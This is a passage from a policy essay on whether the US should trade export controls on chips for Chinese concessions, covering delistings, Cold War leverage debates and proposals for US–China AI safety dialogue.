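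Refusing to negotiate over national security is narrower than refusing to negotiate over the trade rules, because it protects only the rules that officials count as national security measures. Officials decide which rules qualify, so they can apply the term broadly. China's commerce ministry objected to the "generalization of national security" in the same April 2024 statement that endorsed the information exchange.

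### The 27 removals from the Unverified List

On 21 August 2023, a week before Raimondo's meeting with Wang, BIS announced it was removing 27 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List of firms it could not check. News of her visit came out the same day. In *U.S., China agree to talk export controls* (McDonald, 2023), two analysts at the consultancy Eurasia Group suggest that the removals "may have helped grease the wheels" for the trip. The Washington Times (2023) called them a "goodwill gesture".

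BIS gave a more routine explanation, saying its officers had finished checking the firms. Under the policy it announced in October 2022, a foreign government has 60 days to let a requested check go ahead. After that, BIS can put the unchecked company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the much harsher Entity List. A company that passes its check can come off the Unverified List. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023), Axelrod said the removals showed the "concrete benefit" of cooperating.

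There was an exchange of a sort, in that Beijing let the inspectors in and Chinese firms came off the list. But the firms had been listed because BIS lacked evidence about what they were doing with US goods, and the inspections supplied it. Once its officers had visited and found nothing wrong, BIS no longer had a reason to list them. If Beijing had instead offered to buy more American soybeans, BIS would still not have known what the 27 were doing with US goods, and removing them would have meant giving up a control that it still had reason to keep. BIS also applied the same terms to other countries. The other six organisations it removed that day were in Indonesia, Pakistan, Singapore, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

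The decisions before and after August look like those of an agency following its rule rather than trying to please Beijing. In December 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed 26 Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after successful checks. At the same time, it moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because it could not complete their checks, and separately listed 36 others, most of them Chinese. In December 2023, it removed four more Chinese companies from the Unverified List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023). Four days later it added 13 entities, all in China, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023).

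Officials may still have picked the date in August with the trip in mind, but only as a courtesy over timing, since the 27 firms had earned their removal either way. China's foreign ministry credited diplomacy, saying the removals showed that the two countries could settle specific concerns "through communication based on mutual respect", according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Applauds US Decision to Drop Companies From Unverified List* (2023).

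### The forensic institute and fentanyl

The other case is harder to defend as a revision. In May 2020, the US put the Institute of Forensic Science on the Entity List over alleged abuses of Uyghurs and other minorities. The institute belongs to China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs the country's police. According to Reuters, Beijing had long asked why Washington expected its help against fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, while blacklisting the institute. Washington wanted China to crack down on Chinese sellers of precursors, the chemicals traffickers use to make the drug.

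The possibility of a deal was public by July 2023, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the US was weighing one. Two House committees protested to Raimondo on 1 August, and the four lawmakers raised it again in their letter later that month, describing it as a delisting in exchange for "yet another" working group. On 15 November, Biden met China's leader, Xi Jinping, at Woodside in California, and the two governments announced that they would resume cooperation against narcotics. Caixin's *U.S. Removes China Security Ministry Institute From Export Blacklist* (2023) confirms that the institute's removal took effect the next day.

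Officials acknowledged that the timing of the removal was linked to cooperation on fentanyl. On 16 November, State Department spokesman Matthew Miller said that the listing had been "a barrier to achieving cooperation" on precursor chemicals and that removing it was appropriate, according to the South China Morning Post's *US-China relations*. At a House hearing on 12 December, Axelrod called the listing "an impediment to getting China's cooperation on fentanyl". The South China Morning Post's *China ‘not willing’ to cooperate on fentanyl crisis* also reports Kendler's answer that the government cared about both human rights and fentanyl and that the decision had been tough. She added that the departments of Defense, Commerce, Energy and State decide removals unanimously.

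The removal followed the ordinary procedure, with a committee reviewing a "removal proposal" and agreeing to it, but in substance it was a trade. Beijing wanted the institute off the list, Washington wanted action against the chemical sellers, and each got something. Miller and Axelrod both gave fentanyl as the reason, which has no bearing on whether the institute took part in abuses in Xinjiang. When the 27 firms were removed, the reason for listing them no longer applied, whereas officials removed the institute because they decided that action on fentanyl mattered more than keeping it listed.

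Calling the listing a barrier doesn't help much, because China can turn any control into a barrier by refusing to cooperate on something else until the US removes it. Cory Mills, a Republican representative from Florida, made this point at the hearing, saying the deal set a "dangerous precedent" and asking whether the US would take Huawei off the Entity List if China offered to help on climate change.

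It may still have been a good trade, though that is a separate question from whether it was a trade at all. Axelrod said that China had taken concrete actions and that some companies had stopped operating, although it was too early for measurable results. The US had delivered its side at once, but China's would take months to judge, and Beijing could stop at any time. Axelrod said the US would keep monitoring and was not relying on trust, and BIS could have listed the institute again.

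### Which controls the refusal covered

The words of Biden's officials suggest that their rule never covered every name on every list, in which case they didn't break it by delisting the institute in November 2023. Raimondo refused to negotiate on "matters of national security", and the White House officials refused on "technology protection". BIS had listed the institute to punish it for alleged human rights abuses, and the stated purpose was not to keep a strategic technology from China. Raimondo seems to have seen no conflict, since she met Wang in the same week as the delisting and told him that protecting national security was not negotiable.

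Her department's description of the controls did change, however. In August 2023, it said they were narrowly targeted at technologies with clear "national security or human rights impacts". The November version, in the US Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo’s Meeting with Minister of Commerce of China*, refers to technologies that have clear national security impacts "or promote foreign policy objectives". It omitted human rights in the same week that BIS gave up a listing made on human rights grounds, and "foreign policy objectives" is broad enough to include cooperation on fentanyl. The change may only reflect a different drafter. Still, readers of the August version alone would have had little warning that the US might trade a human rights listing.

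The refusal extended beyond chips and export controls. Raimondo rejected China's request about the investment order along with its request about technology. The refusal seems to have covered measures to keep militarily useful technology, and the money to develop it, out of Chinese hands. The chip controls were central to these measures, and there is no sign that Biden's officials ever loosened one in return for something from Beijing. Trump's officials later treated some of the chip controls differently.

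The boundary between national security controls and other controls was never as firm as the phrase "not up for negotiation" implied. BIS had justified the 2022 chip rules partly by China's use of advanced computing to monitor its own citizens, so the rules rested in part on human rights, though their military purpose did not depend on it. The Entity List includes both chipmakers and police laboratories, and the same committee decides on all of them. On the narrow reading, the answer to Mills is that Huawei is a national security case and the institute was not. But the administration never published a list of which entries were national security cases, so Beijing could find out only by asking for entries to be removed.

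## Arguments for refusing to trade security controls

When Raimondo turned down China's requests in Beijing, she spoke as though the refusal needed no defence. Most of the people who have defended it at greater length protested when the second Trump administration began to bargain over export controls in 2025. An older debate, about using Western technology as leverage on the Soviet Union, raised many of the same issues. Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*, an essay from autumn 2025, describes the traditional American view that national security measures "would not be a concession to be traded off" against commercial or other goals. There are five main arguments for that view, but some of them show only that the US should demand a lot in return for easing controls.

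### No concession makes up for a security loss

1. The controls withhold goods that would make China's armed forces stronger.
2. Nothing China could offer would add as much to US security as those goods would take away.
3. So the US should refuse every offer.

Senator Ron Wyden objected to trading away security controls after Trump suspended the Affiliates Rule in November 2025, saying "Our national security shouldn't be up for sale" in his office's press release *Wyden, Schumer, Warren and Cortez Masto Press Trump to Restore Export Controls*. Former officials and policy experts who opposed sales of Nvidia's H20 wrote that the chip would speed up China's most advanced AI work and that China would undoubtedly use the results to support its military, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national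 security advisor in Trump's first term, told Congress that selling China advanced Nvidia chips would "supercharge Beijing's military modernization", according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*.

The second premise is much harder to defend. Wyden's remark is persuasive if China is offering to buy soybeans, but China could also offer something that makes Americans safer, such as a limit on a weapon. In 1958 the economist Thomas Schelling defined the aim of export controls as reducing another country's military strength "sufficiently to warrant any costs" to the country imposing them, including any loss of its own military strength (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). If officials weigh a control's benefits against its drawbacks when they impose it, they can weigh them again when someone offers something in return for removing it. Even Cold War hardliners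 sometimes set conditions for trade. *Economic Leverage on the Soviet Union in the 1980s* (Becker, 1984) recounts that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, opposed President Kennedy's 1963 grain sale to Moscow unless the Soviets tore down the Berlin Wall.

One argument for refusing is that nobody can work out what a fair trade would be. Becker, writing for the Pentagon at the research organisation RAND, noted that arms negotiators already struggled to compare cruise missiles with heavy ballistic missiles. He thought the problem looked insoluble when one side offered economic benefits instead. For example, the West would have to decide how much credit to withhold if Moscow refused to cut its heavy missiles by some percentage. Officials who can't work that out have good reason to demand a wide margin of safety, but it doesn't follow that no offer could provide one. The US has also let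 China buy some AI chips without any concession, including the H20 under Biden. If a chip is safe enough to sell without a concession, it is hard to see why it would be too dangerous to sell with one.

### Delivered chips cannot be recalled

1. Once China has the chips, the US cannot get them back.
2. What China gives in return is a promise about its conduct, which it can break and which the US may be unable to check.
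3. So the US risks paying in full for something it never receives.

In a letter to Trump, Sen. Wyden and other senators complained that the president had suspended the Affiliates Rule for little more than "a temporary truce" (Office of Sen. Wyden, 2025). The truce has lasted so far. In November 2026 China extended its pause on export curbs for gallium, germanium and antimony but kept its options for retaliation open, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026). The US had also only suspended its rule, so each side could reverse its concession, but the US cannot recover what Chinese affiliates buy during the suspension.

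US officials seem to worry about more than being unable to recall chips once they are sold to China. They could reduce that risk by exporting chips gradually. Henry Kissinger, who ran foreign policy under Presidents Nixon and Ford, took this approach with Moscow. *East-West Economic Relations and Soviet Behavior*, a RAND paper by Phillips (1988), quotes him as writing that he granted trade concessions "in measured doses" and favoured projects slow enough to keep Soviet conduct under continued pressure. The method suits chips fairly well, since a large cluster needs thousands of them and they go out of date. Renting would be even easier to reverse, because the owner of a data centre outside China can cut off a customer, so officials worried only about recall should prefer it to selling. But they restricted renting in November 2026 to limit China's ability to train its best models on American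 chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026).

A Chinese developer keeps the model it has trained even if it later loses the chips. Supplying chips in instalments protects the US only if it finds out about a broken promise before it sends the next batch. The US can count shipments of magnets, but it would have far more trouble checking a promise about what a Chinese laboratory does on its own computers. The proposed Chip Security Act, which Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes, would make companies verify that exported AI chips stay in authorised locations. That would help the US keep track of the chips it supplied, but not check whether China was keeping its promises.

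The argument is therefore strong against trading controls for promises about conduct that outsiders can't see. It is much weaker against trading them for goods such as magnets, because China can't take those back after delivery either.

### A price gives China a reason to create things to sell

1. If the US will lift a control in return for something, China gains by finding more things to offer, including harms that it can inflict and then agree to stop.
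2. China will also treat each new US control as an opening bid and respond with demands of its own.
3. So being willing to trade one control makes all the others harder to keep.

China's controls on minerals are the main evidence for the first premise. Cory Combs told a congressional commission in April 2025 that these controls had become a staple of Chinese trade retaliation because they gave Beijing a rare degree of "asymmetrical leverage" (*Cory Combs Testimony*, 2025). Two months later, the American need for rare earths had led Washington to link export controls to trade talks, as Beijing had long asked, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Makes Export Controls Negotiable as Part of China Trade Talks* (2025). The US agreed to undo only about a month's worth of new measures, but Transport Topics' *Export Controls Now on the Table in China Trade Talks* noted the risk that Beijing would now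 demand the removal of older ones. The former officials who opposed the H20 sales also thought giving way could "embolden" Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* (2025).

Washington's own behaviour that spring supported the second premise. The measures it imposed and then gave up included a control on ethane, a raw material for plastics. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* found no clear national security reason for it and called the measures of both governments "merely bargaining chips". After that, Beijing had some reason to wonder whether the next American control was also a bargaining chip. Timing can raise the same doubt about a rule with a serious purpose. Bessent spent months pushing for the November 2026 rule on rented computing, but it came out hours before he left for a summit in China, and the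 Los Angeles Times described it as a message to Beijing.

However, China was building this kind of leverage long before the US was willing to bargain over chip controls. It restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, and it restricted gallium and germanium exports in 2023, while Biden's officials were refusing to trade away any controls. It imposed its April 2025 export controls in response to Trump's tariffs. Refusing to negotiate doesn't remove the incentive to build leverage, because a country can also use retaliation to discourage new controls.

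Defenders of the refusal can argue that it weakened China's leverage over minerals. Biden's officials kept adding chip controls until they left office, regardless of what China did about minerals. In mid-2025, by contrast, the Trump administration reportedly froze new controls to avoid upsetting trade talks in Stockholm, according to Just Security. This contrast fits the argument, but the comparison is imperfect because China's 2025 restrictions did more damage than its earlier ones.

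As a compromise, Just Security recommends that Washington separate "foundational" controls, which it would never trade, from "transactional" ones, which it would impose to gain leverage. This might protect the chip controls if Beijing believed the labels. But openly imposing some controls to trade them away later would give China an excuse to do the same.

### Allies would not stay for an American bargain

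1. The controls on chipmaking tools depend on Japan and the Netherlands, whose companies make many of the tools.
2. Those governments accepted lost sales because Washington told them that security required it.
3. They would not go on accepting them if Washington relaxed its own controls to win benefits for itself.
4. So a trade can cost the US controls that were never part of the deal.

CNAS's *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022), published two months after Biden's first chip rules, called it imperative to get Japan and the Netherlands to match the US limits on chipmaking tools. In July 2025, former officials warned that approving H20 sales to China was "likely to create confusion among both allies and competitors". Other critics expected the approval to hurt US credibility the next time the US asked an ally to restrict exports.

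The Cold War offers some support for the third premise. From 1949 to 1994, the US, most of its NATO allies and Japan ran CoCom, an informal committee that agreed which technologies to keep from the Soviet bloc. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for today's controls, describes CoCom as fragile even though its members faced a common military threat. In one case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

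An episode from the early 1980s comes closest to what the argument predicts. After Poland imposed martial law, the US tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The Europeans were indignant and thought the sanctions hurt them more than Moscow. The US would not ask American farmers to make a similar sacrifice. In August 1983 it signed a long-term agreement to sell the Soviets grain and gave up the right to use those sales for foreign policy.

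The second premise is only partly true of the chip controls. According to Just Security, allied governments already questioned under Biden whether Washington was really after a commercial advantage. They also acted under pressure, since US law applies to many foreign products that rely on American technology. But reluctant allies are probably easier to lose, so their doubts may strengthen the argument.

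The concern about allied cooperation also applies more to chipmaking tools than to chips. American companies design the leading AI chips, and the US can license more H200s for China without Japanese or Dutch approval. The risk is that officials in Japan and the Netherlands will ask why their toolmakers should keep giving up Chinese customers when Nvidia doesn't have to.

### The legal defence rests on security

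1. The US justifies its controls, under its own law and at the World Trade Organization (WTO), on the ground that they protect national security.
2. Offering to drop a control for an unrelated benefit is evidence that security never required it.
3. So trading controls weakens the legal case for all of them.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the government may use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy" and "only to the extent necessary" for two purposes. The first is to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential, to the detriment of US security. The second is to significantly further US foreign policy or to meet international obligations. The act's aims also include preserving the "qualitative military superiority" of the United States.

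In July 2025, two senior House Democrats, Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, quoted the Act's purposes in a letter to Lutnick that objected to bargaining with chip controls (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). Doing so would "undermine the core purpose" of the controls, according to a press release from the Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks (2025).

But the Act allows controls for foreign policy as well as security, so a president could say that a deal with China is foreign policy and that a control he means to trade away furthers it. The Act also provides for the government to add and remove controlled items regularly. It forbids fees for considering a licence application, which is a problem for Trump's plan to take a share of Nvidia's revenue from China, but that clause doesn't mention diplomatic concessions. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks might have a stronger argument in a less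 familiar paragraph, which lets officials use their authority only "in furtherance of all of the objectives" that Congress listed. If a court takes this literally, the test is demanding, because the objectives include both military superiority and keeping American companies competitive.

The US made the international half of the argument in response to a WTO complaint from China. On 12 December 2022, China requested consultations, the first step in a dispute, over the chip measures that the US had taken under the 2018 Act (Taipei Times, 2023). China said the measures broke several trade agreements, including rules that require equal treatment of members and restrict export bans. In a letter about Taiwan's request to join the talks, Pagán (2023), the US ambassador to the WTO, wrote that national security questions were "not susceptible to review" in WTO disputes and could not be resolved there.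 She cited Article XXI of the main trade agreement, which lets members take action they consider necessary for their essential security interests.

If the US offered to lift the chip controls in exchange for larger soybean purchases, China could present the offer as proof that the controls were never necessary. The US holds that no WTO panel may examine whether they are necessary, but panels disagree. When the US made the same defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs, a panel ruled that it had jurisdiction. It then rejected the defence because the US had not imposed the tariffs in a war or other international emergency, according to Third World Network. A panel that took the same approach to chips would probably look at how the US had treated its controls, including any offer to trade them.

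Washington has at least been consistent in arguing that the WTO cannot review a country's use of the national security exception. It supported Japan when South Korea challenged Japanese restrictions on chipmaking materials, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *U.S. says WTO cannot review Japan's use of national security exception*. But it also reserved the right to use the same defence for tax credits on electric cars, as USTR's *Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* records. That makes it harder to believe that Washington regards security as a special case.

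The WTO case matters little in practice, and this is probably the least important of the five arguments. USTR's *Measures on Certain Semiconductor and other Products, and Related Services and Technologies* lists the dispute as pending, and its record of proceedings ends in February 2023.

### An illustration: when a trade pays

A simple calculation helps show how much each argument proves. Suppose China offers a safety commitment in return for chips. Let S be the safety the US gains if China complies, q the chance that it complies, and C the security the US loses by allowing the chip exports. The trade is worth making if q × S is greater than C. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the reasoning and are in arbitrary points of security.

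| Situation | q | S | C | q × S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.4 | 100 | 30 | +10 |
| Compliance is harder to check | 0.2 | 100 | 30 | −10 |
| Allies drop some controls and China makes new demands | 0.4 | 100 | 45 | −5 |
| The same costs, but China offers more | 0.4 | 150 | 45 | +15 |
| 40 points of S are relief from a threat that China created to sell | 0.4 | 60 | 30 | −6 |

The first argument is that C is always larger than S. The argument about broken promises implies a lower q. The arguments about allies and the law imply a higher C, because the US would lose more than the chips. The argument about creating things to sell also implies a higher C, because further demands would follow. It implies a lower true value of S as well, because the US gains nothing overall when China stops a harm it threatened only because it expected a concession for stopping.

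Delivering the chips in instalments can make a trade with a low q worthwhile. In the second row, the US expects to lose 10 points. If it instead divides the chips into four shipments, each a loss of 7.5 points, it can send one, check whether China has complied, and stop if it hasn't. With a 20 percent chance of compliance, the expected gain is 0.2 × (100 − 30) − 0.8 × 7.5 = 8 points. This works only if the US can detect cheating before the second shipment and China keeps complying after the last chip arrives.

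Much also depends on the size of C, which experts disagree about. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls aimed at Soviet electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Chatham House argues that chips are becoming a weaker chokepoint, because smuggling is reportedly widespread and developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. If so, C is smaller than defenders of the controls assume. But China would then have less reason to offer much for the chips, so S might shrink too.

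BIS argued in 2022 that commercial and military uses of chips are hard to tell apart in China. If so, it is hard to identify the chips that look most promising for a trade, which are those worth a lot to Chinese businesses and little to the Chinese military.

Rejecting every offer requires much stronger assumptions than rejecting one. In the third row, the US should reject an offer with S = 100 but accept any offer with S above 112.5. The first argument supports never trading only if C would be greater than S for every possible offer, even if China were certain to comply. The second supports it only if q is close to zero for every kind of promise, including promises to deliver goods. Allied and legal costs add something to C, but a good enough offer would outweigh them.

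The third argument can justify never trading security controls without claiming that no gain could outweigh a loss of security. In a hypothetical case, openness to bargaining lets the US make one trade a year that gains it 10 points, but also leads China to create a new threat each year that sets the US back 15 points before negotiators can remove it. Each trade would benefit the US when judged on its own, but the US would end up 5 points a year worse off than if it had refused them all.

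This is the best case for a fixed rule, but it depends on three assumptions. The first is that China creates fewer threats when it expects the US to refuse, which its earlier mineral controls make doubtful. The second is that Beijing believes the refusal will outlast the current president. The third is that the US can't get most of the benefit by trading only a few minor controls. Trump has been testing something like that limited trade. In November 2026 he said that only older chips should go to China while the two governments discussed a "very comprehensive deal", according to The News International's *Trump says only older US chips should go to China* (2026).

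### Huntington's case for leverage

During the Cold War, some American officials wanted to use technology controls as leverage. *Trade, Technology, and Leverage* (Huntington, Holzman and colleagues, 1978) is a debate about the idea in the journal *Foreign Policy*. Samuel Huntington, a Harvard political scientist who had coordinated security planning on President Carter's National Security Council staff, argued for "economic diplomacy" with Moscow rather than economic warfare or free trade. He wanted the president to be able to offer technology when the Soviets cooperated and close the "technological door" when they did not. He thought rewards worked better than punishments.

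Huntington answered the usual doubts about trading economic benefits for political concessions. Soviet trade was small, but some imports were crucial to key sectors. Moscow could buy many things from Europe or Japan, but the US had a virtual monopoly in several critical areas. Soviet leaders might not want to make such trades, but he expected them to concede more as their economic problems got worse. Nearly all of this could apply to China and advanced chips. In December 2022, CNAS asked whether the US had squandered future leverage by imposing its controls so early. One possible answer, given Huntington's preference for rewards, is that a government can still offer to lift a control that is already in place.

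Carter tried a version of this policy in 1978. After Moscow put human rights activists on trial, his administration cancelled the sale of an American computer to the Soviet news agency Tass and began requiring approval for exports of oil and gas equipment. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security advisor, led the officials who believed such bans could win political concessions. Juanita Kreps, the commerce secretary, led the opposition, according to Time's *Is trade a good weapon?*. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the measures might have contributed to somewhat lighter sentences in the later trials, but admitted it was hard to judge.

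The senators who protested in 2025 told Trump that "Prior Presidents have refused to negotiate away national security controls." The Carter episode shows that this claim is too sweeping, though not badly wrong. Becker found that most attempts at leverage in the early 1980s used grain and credit, and that technology controls played little part.

Critics of leverage anticipated several of the later arguments about China. Richard Pipes, who served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, believed that trade made the Soviets more capable without changing their aims. But even he allowed for directly swapping trade concessions for permission to emigrate. Shulman said the US should not pay "any price for SALT", the treaty to limit nuclear weapons, because arms control had to stand on its own. Biden's officials later took a similar view of talks on AI risk.

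Becker thought Moscow would resist even modest pressure because it would expect giving in once to lead to more demands. He also warned that the West could use its leverage only once, since a benefit given for arms control would not be available for anything else. He thought the West had the best chance if it offered major economic benefits for fairly minor political goals, but most attempts had done the reverse. In a chips-for-safety deal that followed Becker's approach, the US would give up a large part of its lead for a modest commitment.

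## The case for keeping AI safety talks apart from the technology competition

People who want to keep AI safety talks apart from the chip controls reason much as Shulman did about arms control, which he thought had to be handled separately from other issues. They argue that some AI dangers threaten China as well as the United States, so China has its own reason to reduce them, and Washington shouldn't have to offer it concessions to do so.

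### Dangers that both countries face

The standard example is a terrorist who uses an AI model to make a biological weapon. The terrorist could use a model from either country, and an epidemic would cross borders. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, describes such misuse as something "that neither government can contain alone". If so, each government gains by making its own country's models safer, whatever the other one does. Offering concessions in return for safety measures could do harm, because a government that expects concessions has a reason to delay and bargain over the terms.

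An invented example shows when this reasoning works. Suppose China loses 10 points in money and delay by testing new models thoroughly, but the tests prevent 15 points of expected harm in China and 20 in the United States. China comes out 5 points ahead, so it should test even if it gets nothing in return. If Washington offers chips worth 8 points in exchange for testing, China would do better to delay testing until the chips arrive, and it might hold out for 12. Washington would be giving up chips for tests it could have had for nothing, and it would get them later.

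If the tests instead prevent only 6 points of harm in China, testing would leave China 4 points worse off, although the two countries together would gain 16. China then has no selfish reason to test, and a payment could make sense. A shared danger gives China a selfish reason to act only if China's own share of the danger is larger than what it gives up by acting.

Fentanyl was closer to the second case. Most of the victims were American, so Beijing lost little by waiting to cooperate until Washington took the forensic institute off the Entity List.

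Experts disagree about how much Beijing fears AI in the hands of terrorists. In a May 2026 ChinaTalk conversation, *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Chinese officials worry about this less than Americans do. He said they see terrorism as a domestic problem and the United States as the foreign enemy to fear. Sheehan called this idea half-baked, and Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy on Biden's National Security Council staff, thought it was wrong. Gewirtz said he could think of no regime more inclined to plan for the worst than Xi's. He suspected that Beijing had been calm about AI-made weapons because it doubted that AI added much to existing dangers, and that it might be changing its mind.

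Cyberattacks may give China a more pressing reason to act. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown weaknesses in software. Anthropic held it back from the public and let selected organisations use it to repair their systems. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) point out in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that no Chinese institution was among them. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider expected a Chinese laboratory to match Mythos within about nine months. By then, he said, much of the world might have repaired its software, which would leave Chinese systems as the easiest targets for criminals.

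Chinese developers have started to do more about safety without any American concessions. Singer notes that Shanghai AI Lab has built its own tests for extreme risks, and that an Anthropic co-founder found its results similar to his company's. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites figures from the research group Concordia AI showing that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of the most advanced AI rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results with any release over the past year. This is roughly what one would expect if China saw some danger to itself but didn't yet consider it urgent.

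### Talks with nothing for sale

MacCarthy and Schonander want American and Chinese technical experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks. "The dialogue is not a negotiation at all," they write. Neither side would adopt a safety measure in return for the other doing so or for any other concession. They want to start with three problems: cyberattacks, AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable models that could damage critical infrastructure.

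MacCarthy and Schonander would keep both chip controls and Chinese access to the best American models off the agenda of safety talks. They also say, as other supporters of separation seldom do, that Washington must not use the talks "to achieve an aim like export control", by which they mean holding back Chinese models. For example, almost all Chinese models are open source, so anyone can download and modify them. If American negotiators pressed China to stop releasing models this way, Beijing would see it as another way to pursue the goal of the chip controls.

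Beijing already suspects that safety talks could serve the technology competition. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster warned that the talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. If Washington wants Beijing to believe that safety talks are separate from the competition, it has to keep them separate too.

However, developers find it hard to keep safeguards in place once users can modify a model, so open release is one of the main ways a dangerous capability could reach a terrorist. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the experts discuss how to make open models more secure, which they call an unsolved technical problem. Until someone solves it, their rule protects Beijing's freedom to release open models that may endanger both countries.

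Singer proposes narrower talks, confined to extreme risks and beginning with how to test for them. Each side could explain how it organises a "red team", a group that tries to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the fault. But it should not reveal the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data, or specialised biological knowledge that could increase the risk. He says a chips-for-safety deal "ought to be rejected in 2026, just as it was rejected in 2024". He still wants models to meet some baseline standard of testing before release, whereas MacCarthy and Schonander say the talks should not even aim for shared norms.

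Talks like these would also give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, according to former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). China would learn about the US too, which is one reason Singer wants American AI companies to advise the government on what it can safely share.

### Sheehan's "AI safety in parallel"

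MacCarthy and Schonander borrow the idea of parallel action from Sheehan, who has developed it most fully. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) expects each country to reduce AI risks for its own security, "regardless of what the other does". The most important decisions would therefore be domestic. Talks would help each country make better decisions and see what the other was doing.

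Sharing safety methods carries some risk, because a test for a dangerous ability can help a developer build that ability. Sheehan's rule is to share methods that improve safety much more than capability. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, he would probably want even an adversary to use it. If sharing a technique is too risky, the experts could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

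Sheehan thinks the two sides can learn from talks without trusting each other. The Americans can't take a Chinese official's word that his government takes a risk "very seriously", but they can ask detailed questions, and Sheehan thinks the answers often show whether the other side has done serious work. Good answers wouldn't prove that China would act on what it knew, but they would be better than no information, which leads each government to assume that the other is racing ahead without any safeguards.

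He firmly opposes letting China offer more safety in exchange for looser chip controls, mainly because of what safety work requires. Developers don't yet know how to keep AI safe as it grows more powerful, so they will have to keep looking for new problems for years. A government that did this work only to satisfy Washington would do it half-heartedly. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he says, the US should walk away.

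This argument is more persuasive for research than for simple actions. A contract can't easily require sincere curiosity about new risks, but it can require a developer to run a listed test or keep a particular model off the internet. China could do those things properly in return for concessions.

Parallel action also can't produce measures that are worthwhile only if both countries adopt them. Slowing AI development is one example, since a developer that slows down alone may fall behind. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist called for "voluntary slowdowns" until there were shared safety standards, according to Thorbecke. Anthropic had said in June that slower development would probably be good, though very hard to enforce. A slowdown would need a bargain, but chips don't have to be part of it, because each government could offer its own restraint in return for the other's. Sheehan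 treats binding agreements as a bonus for now, and he admits that his approach may not be enough.

### McGuire's "maximum pressure"

Chris McGuire, who led work on US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council staff, also wants talks to deal only with safety, but he expects little from them until the US has tightened its chip controls. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, he calls for "maximum pressure" alongside the dialogue. He accepts that both countries want to keep AI-made bioweapons away from terrorists, but he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind the United States and sees safety talks as a way to get technology.

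McGuire put the American lead at eight months. He thought it could reach 18 or 24 if Washington closed the gaps that let Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent American chips, or make their own with American tools. In his view, China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits on its own models in return for "even modest constraints" on American ones. It would also comply, because it would expect the US to use its better AI to catch cheating. In November 2026 the Trump administration acted on one of those gaps with its rule on rented computing.

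The shared-danger argument is not enough by itself to support McGuire's version. China gives up little by comparing test methods, so self-interest may be enough to bring it into talks. But McGuire ultimately wants China to accept limits that could slow its efforts to catch up, which is a larger sacrifice. MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons as a possible model, because each side announced something it wanted to do anyway. For much the same reason, McGuire says it is no template for harder agreements.

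His version also weakens the separation between safety talks and the technology competition. He keeps chips off the agenda and never suggests easing a control in return for a safety promise, but he wants the controls to change what China will sign. That makes them leverage for a safety agreement, even if American negotiators never mention them. Once Washington says that a control will help produce an agreement, Beijing can reasonably ask which agreement would end the control. It would also have better grounds for its suspicion that safety is another name for containment.

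MacCarthy and Schonander object that McGuire treats the dialogue as arms control. That is slightly unfair, since he says Trump should create the conditions for a later agreement rather than seek one immediately. The more serious problem is in McGuire's own account of Chinese thinking. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and believe Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A strategist who believes that would probably see an offer from the United States, while it is two years ahead, as a plan to keep China behind.

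The history of nuclear talks doesn't show which reaction is more likely. The US and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements in 1963, when the US was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, by which time the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

Tighter controls could make Americans safer even if China never agreed to anything. By McGuire's figures, they would delay a dangerous Chinese model by another 10 to 16 months, giving defenders time to repair software. But that is a reason for the controls whether or not the two governments are talking.

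### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

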